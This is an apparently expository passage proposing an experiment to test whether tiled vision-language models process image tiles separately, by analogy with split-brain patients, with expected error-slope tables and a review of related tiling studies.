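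The search experiments on split-brain patients suggest a test for VLMs. Many VLMs cut a large image into square tiles and run the vision encoder on each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains that patches can exchange information in the encoder only with other patches in the same tile. Within the encoder, the border between two tiles is therefore similar to the cut between the hemispheres, although the language model then receives the tokens from all the tiles.

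Researchers could show a model the same number of coloured shapes either in one tile or split evenly between two, and ask for the colour and shape of each. They would vary the number and compare how steeply errors increase with it in the two layouts. To keep the shapes' size and spacing the same, they could use one arrangement with a narrow gap down the middle and slide it across a blank image two tiles wide. In one position the whole arrangement would fit inside a tile, and in the other the gap would lie on the border between the tiles, so the border would not cut through any shape.

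In a simple model, any two shapes in the same tile have the same small chance of exchanging a feature, so the number of errors should be proportional to the number of such pairs.

| Shapes in total | Pairs, all in one tile | Pairs within tiles, half in each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 28 | 12 |
| 16 | 120 | 56 |

Going from 4 to 16 shapes adds 114 pairs with one tile and 54 with two, so splitting the shapes across two tiles would cut the error slope by slightly more than half. If the interference happened in the language model instead, all 120 pairs among 16 shapes would count in both conditions, and the slopes would be the same.

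As in the split-brain experiments, separate capacities alone wouldn't show a division. Researchers would also need to ask the model whether two shapes match, sometimes with both in the same tile and sometimes with one on each side of the border.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Same slope with one tile and two | The tiles share a limit, probably in the language model |
| Shallower slope with two tiles, accurate comparisons across the border | Each tile has its own capacity, and a later process can use both |
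| Shallower slope with two tiles, comparisons that fail only across the border | A division like that in split-brain patients |
| Steeper slope with two tiles | Combining tiles adds difficulty of its own |

Tracing each wrong feature to its source would also help. If the encoder never processed two tiles together, an exchange of features between shapes in those tiles could arise only after the encoder.

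That condition often fails, because many tiled models also receive a small version of the whole image. Removing this smaller image could cause other problems. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on four tiles without a view of the whole image. Its output no longer indicated when something wasn't in the image, and included invented file paths and function names instead.

That model also reused the same position codes across tiles, with nothing to show which tile a code belonged to. If VLMs find features by position, reused codes could make them swap features between shapes in corresponding places, such as the top left of each tile. That pattern would be evidence of confused positions rather than limited capacity. Sending the tiles as separate images might not solve the problem. In *ResVision*, a model matched an enlarged detail to its place in a scene 72% of the time when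 it saw the detail and the scene together, but only 40% to 58% when it saw the detail alone.

Sliding the arrangement also changes the shapes' position in the image, which might affect accuracy even without a border. A model that doesn't use tiles, such as Qwen2.5-VL, could serve as a control, much as ordinary observers did for the split-brain patients. The test would also need models and displays that produce enough errors to measure a slope, so easy displays wouldn't work for the newest models.

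As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test. In the closest experiment, Ye, Sun and colleagues (*MOAT*, 2025) asked models to count Mahjong pieces in photographs larger than one image tile, then shrank the photographs to fit in one. Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy rose from 52% to 70%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 45% to 48%.

If each tile added capacity, one would expect the opposite. But Ye and colleagues note that tile borders can cut through a piece, so a model may count it twice or miss it. Shrinking the photographs also changed the resolution, and the researchers didn't compare how errors grew with the number of pieces.

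Other experiments with tiles have similar problems, because none kept the size and spacing of the objects fixed while moving only the border. In *Know When to Zoom* (2026), sending photographs as tiles raised the accuracy of four Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 15 percentage points, perhaps because a small object fills more of each image. *FastVLM* (2024) reports that versions of a model with more tiles typically did worse than versions with fewer. In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), a model that received four tiles did well on a test of whether it reported objects that weren't there, but one that received nine tiles without a view of the whole image did poorly.
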